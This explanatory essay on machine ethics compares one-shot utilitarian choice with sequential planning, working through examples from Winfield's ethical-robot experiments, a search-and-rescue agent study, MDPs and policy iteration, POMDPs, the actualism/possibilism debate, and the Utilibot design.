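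A one-shot agent can choose badly even by its own formula. In the illustration, a vehicle that goes to John first can pick up Max afterwards. If Sheila dies, the two rescues give a total of 200 − 100 = 100 before deductions for time and hazards. Rescuing only Sheila while John dies gives 100 − 100 = 0. Driving past Sheila therefore has the higher utilitarian total, provided that the agent calculates to the end of the mission.

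To see how much this matters, the researchers generated 1,000 random maps. Each was a 20 × 20 grid with five victims, five hazard zones of 4 × 4 cells and a deadline of 45 time units. Every agent ran every map under two conditions. In one, entering a hazard cell took six units of time instead of one. In the other it took no extra time but still counted as breaking a rule. The results for the assigned victim in the second condition were:

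| Agent | Makes detours | Avoids hazards | Protects the assigned rescue | Assigned victim rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

The amoral agent never lost its assigned victim, so that person was always within reach. The utilitarian agent lost the assigned victim on more than a third of the maps, and its detours must account for all of those losses. The deontic agent's failures probably have a different cause. It refuses to enter hazard zones, which cover up to a fifth of each map, so it cannot collect anyone inside them.

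When hazards also delayed the agents, the amoral agent's success rate fell to 72.6%, because its direct route ran through the hazards. The deontic and dutiful agents stayed at about 81%. The utilitarian agent had the lowest success rate and took the longest, though it rescued substantially more people in total than the amoral agent.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues say that the results show the limits of "purely utilitarian reasoning". They also describe the problem more narrowly, as one of maximising immediate utility alone, and the experiment supports only this narrower claim. The formula also has no term for John's being the assigned victim, so judging the agents by how often they rescue him measures performance on a goal that the utilitarian agent was not given.

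The number of people saved is a fairer test, and the dutiful agent does better on it. In the condition without time penalties, it rescued an average of 1.540 people per mission, compared with 1.361 for the utilitarian-deontic agent. Both agents follow the same formula and avoid the same hazards, but the dutiful agent has an additional restriction. If an agent were already saving as many people as it could, a further restriction could not increase that number, so the utilitarian-deontic agent must have been missing rescues it could have made.

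Much of the dutiful agent's gain probably comes from looking ahead. Before each detour, it checks whether it can still reach the assigned victim by the deadline, which the other agents don't do. It is also limited to one extra rescue per mission. Since the vehicle holds two people, that limit keeps a seat free for John, while the agents without it can fill both seats with people they happen to pass. The study does not test the deadline check and the limit separately, so we can't tell from the results how much each contributes.

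The experiment also lacks the agent needed to settle the question, one that predicts how many people will be alive at the end of the mission and gives the assigned victim no special weight. Such an agent would probably save at least as many people as the dutiful one. If a detour could save two strangers but would mean John's death, this agent would take it and the dutiful agent would refuse. Commitment adds something to foresight only in cases like this, and whether a robot should keep its commitment then depends on whether duties can outweigh saving more people.

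### Changing course too often

A robot that recalculates from scratch at every moment can respond to new information, but it can also keep undoing its own progress. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) encountered this problem in *Towards an Ethical Robot* with a robot whose "Consequence Engine" simulates its possible actions before it chooses one. They used e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, in a 220 × 180 cm arena with a virtual hole 60 cm across. One robot had the engine and a destination on the far side of the hole. A simpler robot, representing a human who could not see the hole, drove straight towards it.

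Twice a second, the engine simulated about 30 possible moves, looking ten seconds ahead and predicting what would happen to both robots. The paper explains the choice between moves with a simplified case, in which danger runs from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right, into the human's path | 4 | 4 |
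| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here it turns right, which risks a collision but keeps the human out of the hole.

This rule uses predicted consequences, but it does not add them up as a utilitarian rule would. Adding the two columns would also favour turning right in this case, with a total danger of 8 against 10 for standing still. But if a collision rated 6 for each party, the total would be 12, and a robot that minimised the total would stand still. The rule would still send the robot to the right, because 6 is better than 10 for the human. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* describes the robot's ethics as consequentialist and says this approach was chosen for a practical reason, that a simulation can estimate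 consequences.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) explain in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* that the software in the real robots did add numbers, giving each action a weighted score for progress towards the goal, danger to the robot, danger to the "humans" and closeness to them. The designers chose weights that reproduced the priority for human safety. The score is still not a total of everyone's well-being, because it mixes the robot's progress towards its goal with danger to others.

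With one "human" in the arena, the robot succeeded in every run. It left its route, drove close enough to make the "human", itself a robot, swerve away from the hole, and then continued to its destination. The researchers then added a second "human", also heading for the hole from the same distance. In 33 runs, the robot saved one of the two in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14 (Winfield 2014, *On internal models part 2 ethical robot*). The published paper reports the same results as percentages, with at least one rescue in about 58% of runs and two in 9%.

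The robot clearly had time to save one of them. Winfield found from the videos that it failed because it "dithers". It starts towards one "human", detects that the other is in danger too, turns, and loses the time it needed to reach either. In one run described in the paper, it detected danger to both after 5.7 seconds, and 10.5 seconds into the run it was too late to save either. It then turned round and carried on to its destination.

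This happened even though the controller looked ten seconds ahead, so the failure differs from the one in the search-and-rescue study. The controller kept no record of which "human" it had been heading for, and it chose again from scratch every half-second. With perfect estimates that might not matter, because every step towards one person makes that person easier to reach and the other harder, which should strengthen the case for carrying on. But when two options are nearly tied, a small error in the estimates can reverse their order, and each reversal wastes time.

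Suppose two people will reach a hole in six seconds and the robot needs four seconds to intercept either of them. It sets off towards one, turns back after a second, and returns to its starting point with exactly four seconds left. If it turns back again, it can't reach either person in time. Each turn looks harmless on its own because the two rescues score almost the same. A robot that compares only the latest scores never evaluates the series of turns that causes the loss.

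Starting afresh also had an advantage. The engine assumed that the other robot would move in a straight line at a constant speed, which was never quite true. Because the engine recalculated from current positions, its errors shrank as the two robots got closer, and Winfield and colleagues credit this for the reliable rescues with one "human". A robot that fixed its plan at the start would avoid dithering but might drive to the wrong place.

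One compromise is to let the robot keep its current target unless another is better by some margin. The margin has to be larger than the usual error in the estimates but small enough that the robot still switches when, for example, the person it is heading for stops walking. Winfield and colleagues considered a rule for choosing between the two "humans" but deliberately left it out because they thought it needed an ethical basis, not an engineering one. That is a reasonable argument about whom to save, but it is less convincing about whether to stick with the choice, since one rescue is better than none on almost any ethical view. A reader of Winfield's post made a similar point by quoting Isaac Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, in which a robot facing an exact tie picks at random and then keeps to its choice.

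Later versions changed other parts of the design. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the original engine evaluated every move on a grid, while a successor for Nao humanoid robots sampled only some of the options. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) describes experiments with two Naos where a separate "ethical layer" checked predicted outcomes against rules and could block or impose an action. Only one Nao stood in for a human, so the robot never had to choose between two people. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues also use a separate ethical layer to moderate the rest of the robot's behaviour in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*.

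Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the original engine so that they could prove properties of it. Their version ranks types of agent, with humans ahead of robots. It keeps the actions with the least total harm to humans, then keeps those with the least harm to the robot, and chooses the remaining action that ends nearest the goal. They tested it on a 5 × 5 grid with a hole in the middle and two humans, each with a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at every step. The robot could reach any square in one move, so turning round took no time and it could not dither as the e-puck had.

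Model checking, which examines every possible run of a program, showed that the engine never selected an action predicted to drop a human into the hole unless every other action was predicted to do the same. It also showed that whenever the robot detected a human in danger and had a safe path to that person, the person did not fall. Even so, the probability that one of the humans fell into the hole was about 72%.

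The cause was the robot's opening move. Before either human was in danger, it always went to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal. The hole then lay between it and one of the humans, and by the time that person needed help, the robot had no safe path. The move's predicted outcome was harmless, so a proof about predicted outcomes could not rule it out. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the engine simulates only a single action, so it cannot detect when an action will leave the robot with only unethical ones.

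## The case for planning over sequences of actions

A robot can avoid traps like this one if it values each action by its immediate result plus the best the robot can do from the resulting state. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, argue for this approach and observe that most existing systems in machine ethics take the action they prefer at the moment.

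Their main example shows how looking further ahead can change a decision. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin. He can wait two hours for his next delivery, or take insulin from his neighbour Carla without her permission. Each hour of waiting has a 0.6 chance of killing him. If he takes Carla's insulin, there is a 0.15 chance that only he dies, a 0.15 chance that only she dies and a 0.1 chance that both die. With a utility of −10 for each death, taking the insulin has an expected utility of −5.

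Waiting for one hour scores −6 and taking the insulin scores −5, so taking it is slightly better even when the calculation covers only one hour. If the theft itself counts as a harm of 2, taking the insulin drops to −7, and waiting is better over one hour. Over two hours, however, waiting scores −6 + 0.4 × (−6) = −8.4, because Hal has to survive the second hour too, so taking the insulin is again the better option.

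### Markov decision processes

Engineers usually model problems of this kind as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts:

- a set of states that the world can be in
- a set of actions
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$
- a reward $R(s, a)$, the expected short-term value of taking action $a$ in state $s$.

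"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A designer can usually meet this condition by putting the relevant history into the state. For example, a kitchen robot's state should include how long ago it mopped.

*Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook, illustrates sequential planning with a robot on a 4 × 3 grid. The robot starts in one corner and moves until it reaches one of two exits, which are worth +1 and −1. Each remaining square has a reward of −0.04. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. One-shot choice gives the robot no basis for choosing its first move, because every move leads to a square with the same reward.

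A fixed list of moves is not much better. The good exit is five moves away, and a robot that followed a five-move list regardless of where it ended up would reach that exit with a probability of only about 0.33. The robot needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. If it slips sideways, it looks up the action for the square it is now in.

### The value of what comes next

The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total of rewards. Let $V^*(s)$ be that total for a robot that starts in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, named after Richard Bellman:

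$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big].$$

The first term in the brackets is the immediate reward. The second is the average value of the states the action might lead to, multiplied by the discount factor $\gamma$. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward once for every step before it arrives. If $\gamma$ is 0, the second term disappears and the equation describes one-shot choice.

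The equation defines the value of each state in terms of the values of others. There is one such equation for every state, and when $\gamma$ is below 1, exactly one set of values satisfies them all, so the values are well defined despite the apparent circularity.

A robot that has these values can go back to comparing only the next states. At the start of the grid, moving up leads to states with an average value of 0.746, compared with 0.671 for moving right, so up is better. Following the rule of maximum expected utility (MEU) one step at a time is now optimal because the utility of each outcome includes the value of the best continuation.

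Those values are hard to find. A designer can decide that a fall is worth −500 by thinking about falls, but the value of being in the hall with a wet mop and half the battery left depends on everything the robot might do next, so it has to be computed from the model.

### Deciding when to recharge

Cloos chose a method called policy iteration for this computation. It starts with any policy and repeats two steps:

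1. **Policy evaluation.** Calculate the value of every state if the robot keeps following the current policy.
2. **Policy improvement.** For each state, check whether a different action, followed by the current policy, would be worth more. If so, change the policy.

Policy iteration stops when no change to the policy would improve it. It must eventually stop, because there are finitely many policies and each round before the last produces a better one. Its first step, evaluating the current policy, is easier than solving the Bellman equation directly. The policy already fixes the action in each state, so the equations contain no maximum and are linear.

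In an invented example, a robot has two working states, charged and low on battery. When charged, it helps someone, which has a reward of 10 and runs the battery low. When low, it can help once more for another reward of 10 and then shut down for good, or it can recharge for a reward of 0 and return to the charged state. The discount factor is 0.9.

Suppose the first policy is always to help. A low battery is then worth 10, since the robot helps once and shuts down. A full battery is worth 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19. In the improvement step, recharging a low battery scores 0 + 0.9 × 19 = 17.1. This is more than 10, so the policy changes to recharging when the battery is low.

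The values under the new policy satisfy

$$V_{\text{charged}} = 10 + 0.9\,V_{\text{low}}, \qquad V_{\text{low}} = 0.9\,V_{\text{charged}},$$

which gives 52.6 for a full battery and 47.4 for a low one. Helping when low would still be worth only 10, so the policy stays the same and the calculation ends. A one-shot robot would compare 10 with 0, help twice and never work again. A better total doesn't answer the moral objection of somebody who urgently needs help and has to wait for the robot to recharge.

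The first estimate of 17.1 was far too low because it was calculated as if the robot would run its battery flat the next time. It was still high enough to produce the right change.

Recharging does not win at every discount factor. In the first round, it beats helping when

$$\gamma(10 + 10\gamma) > 10,$$

which means that $\gamma^2 + \gamma$ must exceed 1, and so $\gamma$ must exceed 0.618. The threshold is the same for a robot that goes on recharging for ever. Below it, the later rewards shrink so quickly that one more act of help now outweighs all of them.

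### How far ahead to look

Since the discount factor can reverse the decision, a designer needs a reason for choosing its value. One reason to discount at all is to keep the totals finite. *Decision Processes*, from the same textbook as *One-Off Decisions*, points out that without discounting, a reward of 1 at every step for ever has the same infinite total as a reward of 100 at every step for ever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are 10 and 1,000, which the robot can compare.

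The textbook also suggests interpreting the discount factor as the probability that the agent survives each step. The robot should then recharge if that probability is above 61.8%. A robot that will probably break down before it can use a full battery should help while it can. Neither reason implies that a benefit to someone matters less because it comes later, which is a separate ethical question.

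A designer can instead set a horizon, a fixed number of steps after which nothing counts. The best action may then depend on how much time is left. If the robot's battery is low and its owner will retire it in two steps, recharging and then helping is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, while helping now is worth 10, so it should help now. With three steps left, it can recharge and then help twice, which is worth 17.1, so it should recharge first.

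Value iteration, the other standard way to solve an MDP, lengthens the horizon one step at a time. In an example from *Decision Processes*, Sam decides each weekend whether to party or relax. Partying has the higher immediate reward, 10 versus 7 when Sam is healthy and 2 versus 0 when Sam is sick. With one weekend to go, partying is therefore the best choice in both cases.

With two weekends to go and a discount factor of 0.8, the best choice for a sick Sam changes from partying to relaxing. Relaxing gives Sam a 50% chance of recovery and partying only 10%, so relaxing scores 4.8 and partying 4.24. Many further rounds of calculation raise these values to 23.8 and 22, but relaxing remains the better choice. Similarly, the grid robot's policy at a discount factor of 0.9 is optimal after four rounds, when the largest error in its values is still 0.46. A planner can therefore find the right actions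 long before its values are accurate, which matters for a robot with little time to calculate.

### The Utilibot's planner

The Utilibot's planner turns the robot's dynamic decision network into an MDP. The network supplies the transition probabilities, the designers attach a reward to each outcome state, and policy iteration finds the policy. Kolker and colleagues cite the design as an example of using MDPs and policy iteration to maximise expected utility.

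Cloos uses the rewards to settle conflicts between speed and safety. He doesn't want the robot to take a cautious "long route" to someone having a stroke or to the phone, so he would give a high positive reward for reaching either of them and a high negative reward for every other state.

The grid in *Making Complex Decisions* shows how strongly such penalties can affect behaviour. From one square, the robot can take a short cut past the bad exit or go the long way round. It goes the long way round if each step has a reward of −0.04, but takes the short cut and risks slipping into the bad exit if the reward is between −0.4278 and −0.0850. At −1.6284 or below, it heads for the nearest exit, even if that is the bad one, because the extra steps to the good exit would lose more reward than the good exit would add.

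The Utilibot's designers would want something like the middle setting, but Cloos gives no numbers for these rewards. The extreme setting would be dangerous. On his scale, death has a utility of −1000. Suppose each minute of an emergency also counts as −200, and the emergency ends if the person dies. Without discounting, six more minutes of emergency would count as −1200, which is worse than immediate death. Each number looks reasonable on its own, so the designers would probably notice the problem only by examining the policy the two produce together.

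His other example is a robot that sprays cleaner on a kitchen counter where there is fruit. He gives spraying food a negative reward and says the robot must also learn to link it with the harm that follows if someone eats the food. In principle, the planner needs only the later harm, because the Bellman equation already lowers the value of spraying if the model includes the chance that someone eats the fruit and becomes ill. Adding an immediate penalty for the same harm counts it twice.

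Discounting gives the designers a reason to add the penalty anyway. Suppose the poisoning has a utility of −400 and would happen 50 steps after the robot sprays the fruit. With a discount factor of 0.9, it counts for only 0.9⁵⁰ × (−400), or about −2, when the robot decides. A slightly cleaner counter could outweigh it. The designers could instead use a discount factor closer to 1, though the calculation would take longer. Cloos doesn't specify a discount factor, and the right one depends on how long a step lasts, since a factor of 0.9 per second discounts the future much faster than 0.9 per day.

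### When the robot can't see the whole state

An MDP assumes that the robot always knows which state it is in. For the first version of the Utilibot, Cloos relies on a laboratory flat full of sensors to make this roughly true. For the second, he plans to replace the MDP with a partially observable MDP (POMDP), which adds the probability of each observation in each state. The robot doesn't know the state, so it keeps a probability for every state it might be in. Together, these probabilities are called its belief state. The robot updates them after each action and observation, and its policy gives an action for each belief state.

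The first version arguably needs this too. *Sequential Decisions*, from the same textbook as *One-Off Decisions*, notes that an agent needs to act just to gain information only when it can't observe everything. A robot that could see the full state of the kitchen would already know whether Ben was planning to come in. In a plain MDP, asking him would therefore have no value, yet Cloos wants the first Utilibot to ask its user this question. The designers could avoid this by making the robot's information part of the state, so that "Ben has said he is staying out" becomes a state of its own, but that would already be a simple kind of belief state.

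The kitchen example shows how a belief state works. The plan of asking first is worth 6 if Ben always answers truthfully. If his answer is instead right 90% of the time, whatever he is going to do, the probability that he stays out and says so is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the probability that he says he is staying out but walks through is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. He therefore says he is staying out with probability 0.66, and the chance that he walks through after saying this is 0.03 / 0.66, or about 4.5%.

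| Ben's answer | Probability | Chance he walks through | Value of mopping | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying out | 0.66 | 4.5% | 7.73 | Mop |
| Walking through | 0.34 | 79.4% | −29.7 | Wait |

The plan is now worth −1 + 0.66 × 7.73 + 0.34 × 0 = 4.1. Ben's mistakes reduce its value by 1.9. Of this, 1.2 comes from the times he says he is staying out and then crosses the wet floor, and 0.7 from the times the robot waits for no reason. Asking is still better than waiting (0) or mopping straight away (−5).

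The same calculation gives an action for every probability $p$ that Ben walks through. Mopping at once is worth 10 − 50$p$, and asking first is worth 8 − 13$p$. A robot that may ask only once should mop if $p$ is below about 5.4%, wait if $p$ is above about 61.5%, and ask in between.

This policy is simple because it depends on a single probability. But in a home, many facts are hidden from the robot, and the number of possible plans grows so quickly that POMDPs are usually much harder to solve than MDPs. *Making Complex Decisions* still describes them as unavoidable because the real world is a POMDP.

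### Decision networks with more than one decision

The one-shot limit that Cloos describes applies only to networks with a single decision. *Sequential Decisions* defines a decision network as a representation of a finite sequential decision problem, and the textbook uses the name "single-stage decision network" for the one-shot kind. Decision analysts had been using networks for sequences since the 1980s, when Ronald Howard, James Matheson and Ross Shachter did much of the early work. Shachter and Joseph Tatman later showed how to combine these networks with dynamic programming, which solves a long problem by solving its later parts first.

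The textbook's example is an agent that may hear a report of people leaving a building. It can check for smoke and then decide whether to call the fire department. Checking lowers utility by 20, calling lowers it by 200, and failing to call when there is a fire lowers it by 5,000. The network has two decision nodes in a fixed order. The arrows into each node show what the agent will know when it makes that decision, so the choice about calling can depend on what it saw when it checked.

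The algorithm starts with the last decision. For every combination of facts that the agent might know by then, it works out whether calling is better. It then replaces that decision with the best values it has found, which leaves a network with one fewer decision, and repeats.

Suppose that smoke appears if and only if there is a fire, and that the probability of fire is 10%. Calling without checking costs 200. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.1 × 5,000 = 500. Checking first and calling only if there is smoke has an expected cost of 20 + 0.1 × 200 = 40.

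A dynamic decision network, the kind that Cloos uses, can also support planning over sequences of actions. *Decision Processes* explains that a designer can unfold one into an ordinary decision network by copying its facts and its action for each later moment, up to a chosen horizon. The textbook adds that the method for solving decision networks corresponds to value iteration. So the Utilibot could use its network to plan a sequence of actions if its designers included a decision at each moment and solved for all of them together.

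The MDP is still a sensible choice for a household robot because the robot's work has no fixed last decision. A stationary policy, which gives the same action whenever the robot is in the same state, suits such work. In a decision network, each decision also depends on what the agent knew and did at every earlier stage, unless the agent can observe the whole state, so even the fire example, with only two yes-or-no decisions, has 1,024 possible policies.

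### Can the robot rely on its own later choices?

The Bellman equation values each action by its best continuation, but the robot might not carry out that continuation. Philosophers have debated the same issue for human agents since the 1960s. In *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, Cohen and Timmerman trace the debate to an argument that utilitarianism is incoherent.

Hector-Neri Castañeda made that argument in 1968. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains it with the case of a teacher whose best course is to open the window and shut the door. If he ought to do both, he ought to do each. But if an act is obligatory only when it is better than every alternative, then each of the two acts must be better than the other, which is impossible.

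One reply is that the two acts are not alternatives, because the teacher can do both. Another is to specify when each act takes place and compare it only with other acts at that time. The Bellman equation takes the second approach, comparing only the actions available in a given state. Harold Zellner showed that this leaves a problem, because a first act may be best only if the second one follows, and the agent may not do the second.

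The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith introduced in 1978. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave another version in 1986. A graduate student asks the professor to review a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and reviews it, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job. If she agrees and never reviews it, the student will get no job at all. The professor can review the paper, but if she agrees to, she will not do it.

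Possibilists say she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of acts she can perform. Actualists say she ought to decline, because agreeing would actually lead to a worse outcome than declining.

The possibilist and actualist views are analogous, but not identical, to two ways of valuing a robot's action. The possibilist's value is like the value of taking the action and then following the optimal policy, while the actualist's is like the value of taking it and then following the policy the robot will actually follow. *Decision Processes* defines these values as $Q^*(s,a)$ and $Q^\pi(s,a)$, where $\pi$ is the policy followed after the action.

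Whether the robot assumes it will act optimally later or predicts what it will actually do would matter when the Utilibot makes tea, a task Cloos includes to test whether it turns the stove off afterwards. Suppose a cup of tea with the burner off is worth 5, and a burner left on is worth −200. If the robot then follows the optimal policy, starting the tea is worth 5. But if it gets interrupted and leaves the burner on one time in ten, starting the tea is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−200) = −15.5. A robot that assumed it would behave perfectly would start the tea anyway, which would be wrong unless it could get its failure rate below about 2.4%.

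Policy iteration can close this gap if the planner controls the later choice. Suppose the initial policy is not to make tea, and to leave the burner on if the kettle has already boiled. In the first round, starting the tea scores badly because the robot would leave the burner on, so the robot continues to make no tea. But the same round changes the policy for a boiled kettle to turning the burner off, which is clearly better. In the second round, starting the tea leads to a safe result, so the policy changes to making tea. The method evaluates actions by what the robot would do later under its current policy, as an actualist would, but it keeps improving that policy until the robot will follow the best continuation.

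It can't do this if the fault is outside the planner's control. The Utilibot also has a reactive layer that responds to events in real time. If that layer sometimes makes the robot drop a task halfway through, planning can't prevent it, so the designers should include the failure in the transition probabilities and let the planner treat it like any other risk. Even a possibilist could accept this, because the best series of acts has to be one the agent can perform, and this robot can't reliably turn the burner off. The professor, by contrast, could review the paper if she chose to.

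Possibilism can require the professor to do something that leads to the worst result. In one version of the case, it implies that she ought to agree to review the paper even though the student then gets no job offers and commits suicide. Possibilists reply that she also has a conditional obligation to decline, given that she will not review the paper. The main complaint against actualism is that it excuses people too easily, since the professor's own unreliability frees her from a duty she could have fulfilled. Similarly, the robot's owner might be glad that it refuses to make tea while it is unreliable, but would still want someone to repair it.

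Some philosophers combine the two views. *Moral Obligations* does so by distinguishing two moral "oughts". Timmerman (2019), in *Effective altruism's underspecification problem*, prefers a version that is possibilist about what makes an action right and actualist about how an agent should decide. On that view, the professor acts rightly only if she agrees and writes the review, but when deciding, she should take her habits into account and decline.

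## The case that utilitarianism judges actions but should not be the robot's way of choosing

Timmerman's view of Professor Procrastinate separates what makes an action right from how an agent should decide. Utilitarians drew a similar distinction in the nineteenth century. They kept total well-being as the criterion of rightness but allowed an agent to choose its actions by some other method. A household robot built on this view might never add up anyone's utility, but its designers would still judge it by how much good it did.

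### Bentham, Mill, Sidgwick and Hare

Bentham had already excused people from calculating before every judgement. John Stuart Mill went further in *What Utilitarianism Is*, a chapter of his book *Utilitarianism*. Critics had complained that nobody has time, before acting, to work out an action's effect on the general happiness. Mill replied that, by the same reasoning, Christians could not guide their conduct by the Bible, because they can't read both Testaments before everything they do. He argued that humanity has had its whole past to learn what murder, theft and lying tend to lead to, and that everyday moral rules record the results. In the same way, sailors go to sea with the Nautical Almanack, a book of astronomical tables, "ready calculated".

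Mill thinks that people can improve these rules and that nearly all of them have exceptions. He reserves direct appeals to utility for cases in which two rules conflict. He also thinks that most people usually need to consider only the few individuals their actions affect, provided they don't violate anyone else's rights. That gives some support to the first version of the Utilibot, which considers a single user, but the robot would need a way to check that it wasn't violating a visitor's rights.

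Henry Sidgwick states the distinction more directly in *Methods of Ethics*, where he writes that the end that supplies the criterion of rightness need not be the end at which people consciously aim. If experience shows that people produce more happiness when they act from motives other than universal benevolence, utilitarians should prefer those motives. Sidgwick is discussing motives, but the same reasoning applies to methods of choosing. He calls comparing all the foreseeable pleasures and pains of each alternative the "most obvious method" for a utilitarian, but another method might produce more happiness. Experience would have to show that it does, so the issue is partly empirical.

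*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, a paper on machines that make medical decisions, explains how the twentieth-century philosopher R. M. Hare divided moral thinking into two levels. At the critical level, a person with full information and enough time picks the action with the best consequences. In everyday life people have neither, so they should follow rules of thumb that generations of experience have produced. The philosopher Gary Varner calls these Intuitive Level System (ILS) rules. He notes that pilots use the same initials for the Instrument Landing System, which keeps an aircraft on the right path when the pilot can't see it.

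### How the criterion can favour another procedure

The argument against choosing by calculation starts from the utilitarian criterion itself:

1. An action is right if no alternative produces more total well-being.
2. Calculating which action that is takes time and information, and acting later or gathering information can itself affect people's well-being.
3. The calculation can also be wrong, because the agent's probabilities, utilities or list of options may be wrong.
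4. An agent that calculates before every choice may therefore produce less well-being than one that uses a simpler method.
5. Where that is so, whoever designs or trains the agent does more good by giving it the simpler method.

Suppose the Utilibot's user collapses, and calling an ambulance at once has an expected utility of 90. If the robot first spent thirty seconds comparing every available plan, it would find one worth 93, but the delay would reduce that to 85. The robot should therefore call at once. It can't work this out by comparing the two plans' utilities, because it would need the thirty seconds to find the second plan, so somebody has to decide in advance when the robot should stop calculating.

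Preparing a utilitarian calculation can take far longer than doing the arithmetic. In *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, the roboticist Benjamin Kuipers (2018) describes what a formal analysis of one medical decision requires. An expert lists the possible outcomes, searches the medical literature for their probabilities and interviews the patient at length about how good or bad each would be. The analyst then checks how far errors in these estimates could change the answer. Kuipers concludes that nobody can carry out such an analysis for an urgent decision, though it may help people judge afterwards whether a quick decision was justified.

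Some of the reasons for giving people rules don't apply to machines. Anderson and colleagues hoped machines would be impartial, and *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* points out that a computer doesn't tire or take short cuts. But a machine can still make the errors in step 3. A tireless robot in Ana and Ben's kitchen would still mop at the wrong time if it misjudged the probability that Ben was about to walk through.

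The argument therefore depends mainly on step 4, which will be true of some tasks and false of others. The best way to find out which would be to compare the results of robots that use each method.

### Cloos's reply to two objections

Cloos uses the distinction to defend utilitarianism against two objections from other machine ethicists. Anderson, Anderson and Armen wrote in 2004 that act utilitarianism requires an agent to do what will actually have the best consequences, which nobody can know in advance. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser argued in 2000 that nobody could calculate all the consequences of every available action, for everyone and for all time, quickly enough to act on the answer.

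Cloos replies that both objections mistake a criterion for a decision procedure. Most utilitarians, he says, use utility to specify what would make an action right, but don't require anyone to establish that an action meets this standard before choosing it. A robot can therefore use a separate procedure, and Cloos picks decision theory, with its rule of maximum expected utility (MEU).

This defence of the moral theory works because an account of what makes an action right can be true even if nobody can apply it, just as there is a fastest route across a city even if no driver can find it. But a robot has to choose something, so we still have to ask whether the objections apply to the procedure that Cloos gives it.

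MEU largely answers the omniscience objection because it needs probabilities, not certain knowledge of the outcome. This answer depends mostly on expected utility and very little on the distinction between criterion and procedure. Cloos would have had the same answer if he had also made expected utility the criterion. The robot still needs sound probabilities, and effects missing from its model remain a problem.

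The objection about computation still applies almost unchanged. To apply MEU, a robot has to list its actions, predict their possible outcomes and average the utilities, which is close to the procedure that Cloos says utilitarians needn't follow. He describes the robot as using decision-theoretic tools "to calculate the right action". The calculation is smaller because the Utilibot tracks only one person's vital signs and a limited set of household dangers.

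On the two-level view, a robot may leave things out of its calculation only if the smaller calculation produces good results by the full utilitarian criterion. Cloos offers no test of whether it does. A robot that protected its user's blood pressure by waking the neighbours every night could maximise expected utility on its own scale and still fail the full criterion, which supposedly justifies using that scale.

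### Rules and remembered cases

The simplest alternative is a rule that designers choose for its results. In the earlier stroke example, giving aspirin had an expected utility of −6.5. The designers could do this calculation once and tell the robot never to give aspirin to someone with signs of a stroke. The robot would then have to recognise the signs but not weigh possible outcomes.

The best rule can depend on what other people do. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, give the example of a driver joining a main road from a side street. In some parts of the world, drivers on the main road expect others to push in, and they make room for them. Elsewhere drivers don't expect this, so pushing in could cause an accident, and waiting for a gap has higher expected utility. Designers with one utilitarian criterion could therefore install different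 rules in different countries.

Kuipers thinks rules alone are too simple for the situations a robot will meet. He proposes adding a memory of cases, each with a situation, the action someone took, the situation that resulted and a moral evaluation. If the robot came across two people arguing, it might retrieve one case in which a fight ended in a killing, marked "bad", and another in which an argument ended in agreement, marked "good". It would then adapt what people did in the good case.

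In this design, the robot does its utilitarian analysis after it has acted, when there is time to reflect. It evaluates the result and stores a new case or rule. It can also look for an earlier point at which a different choice would have avoided the trouble. A self-driving car that has narrowly missed a child could learn to slow down whenever a ball rolls out from between parked cars. The opening move that trapped Dennis and colleagues' robot on the wrong side of the hole looked harmless when the robot made it, but the same kind of review might have identified it as the source of the trouble.

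Learning from outcomes can also mislead the robot. Suppose it withholds aspirin from 100 stroke patients, 85 of whom have clots, and marks each decision by how it turned out. Aspirin would have helped those 85, so the robot marks their cases "bad". If it then follows the majority of similar cases, it will start giving aspirin, even though this would do much more harm in total to the other 15 than good to the 85. The robot has to record how good or bad each result was, or judge each decision by the evidence available at the time. Kuipers's architecture is a proposal, and he lists as an open problem whether evaluated cases like these can support a useful model of moral reasoning.

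### Policies prepared in advance

A policy computed in advance is the closest thing in robotics to Mill's almanac. Cloos suggests that engineers could also use the policy from the Utilibot's planner to design the robot's fast, reactive layer. In an emergency, the robot would then look up the action for its current state instead of stopping to do the slow planning.

This saves time when the robot has to choose, but it doesn't protect the robot from mistakes in its model. If the planner underestimates the risk of a fall, the policy will contain the same mistake in every state where that risk matters. An almanac is also easier to keep accurate, because the stars don't react to the sailors who use it. Ben might start coming home at a different time, or use another door because the robot keeps mopping the hall, and the planner would then have to recalculate the policy.

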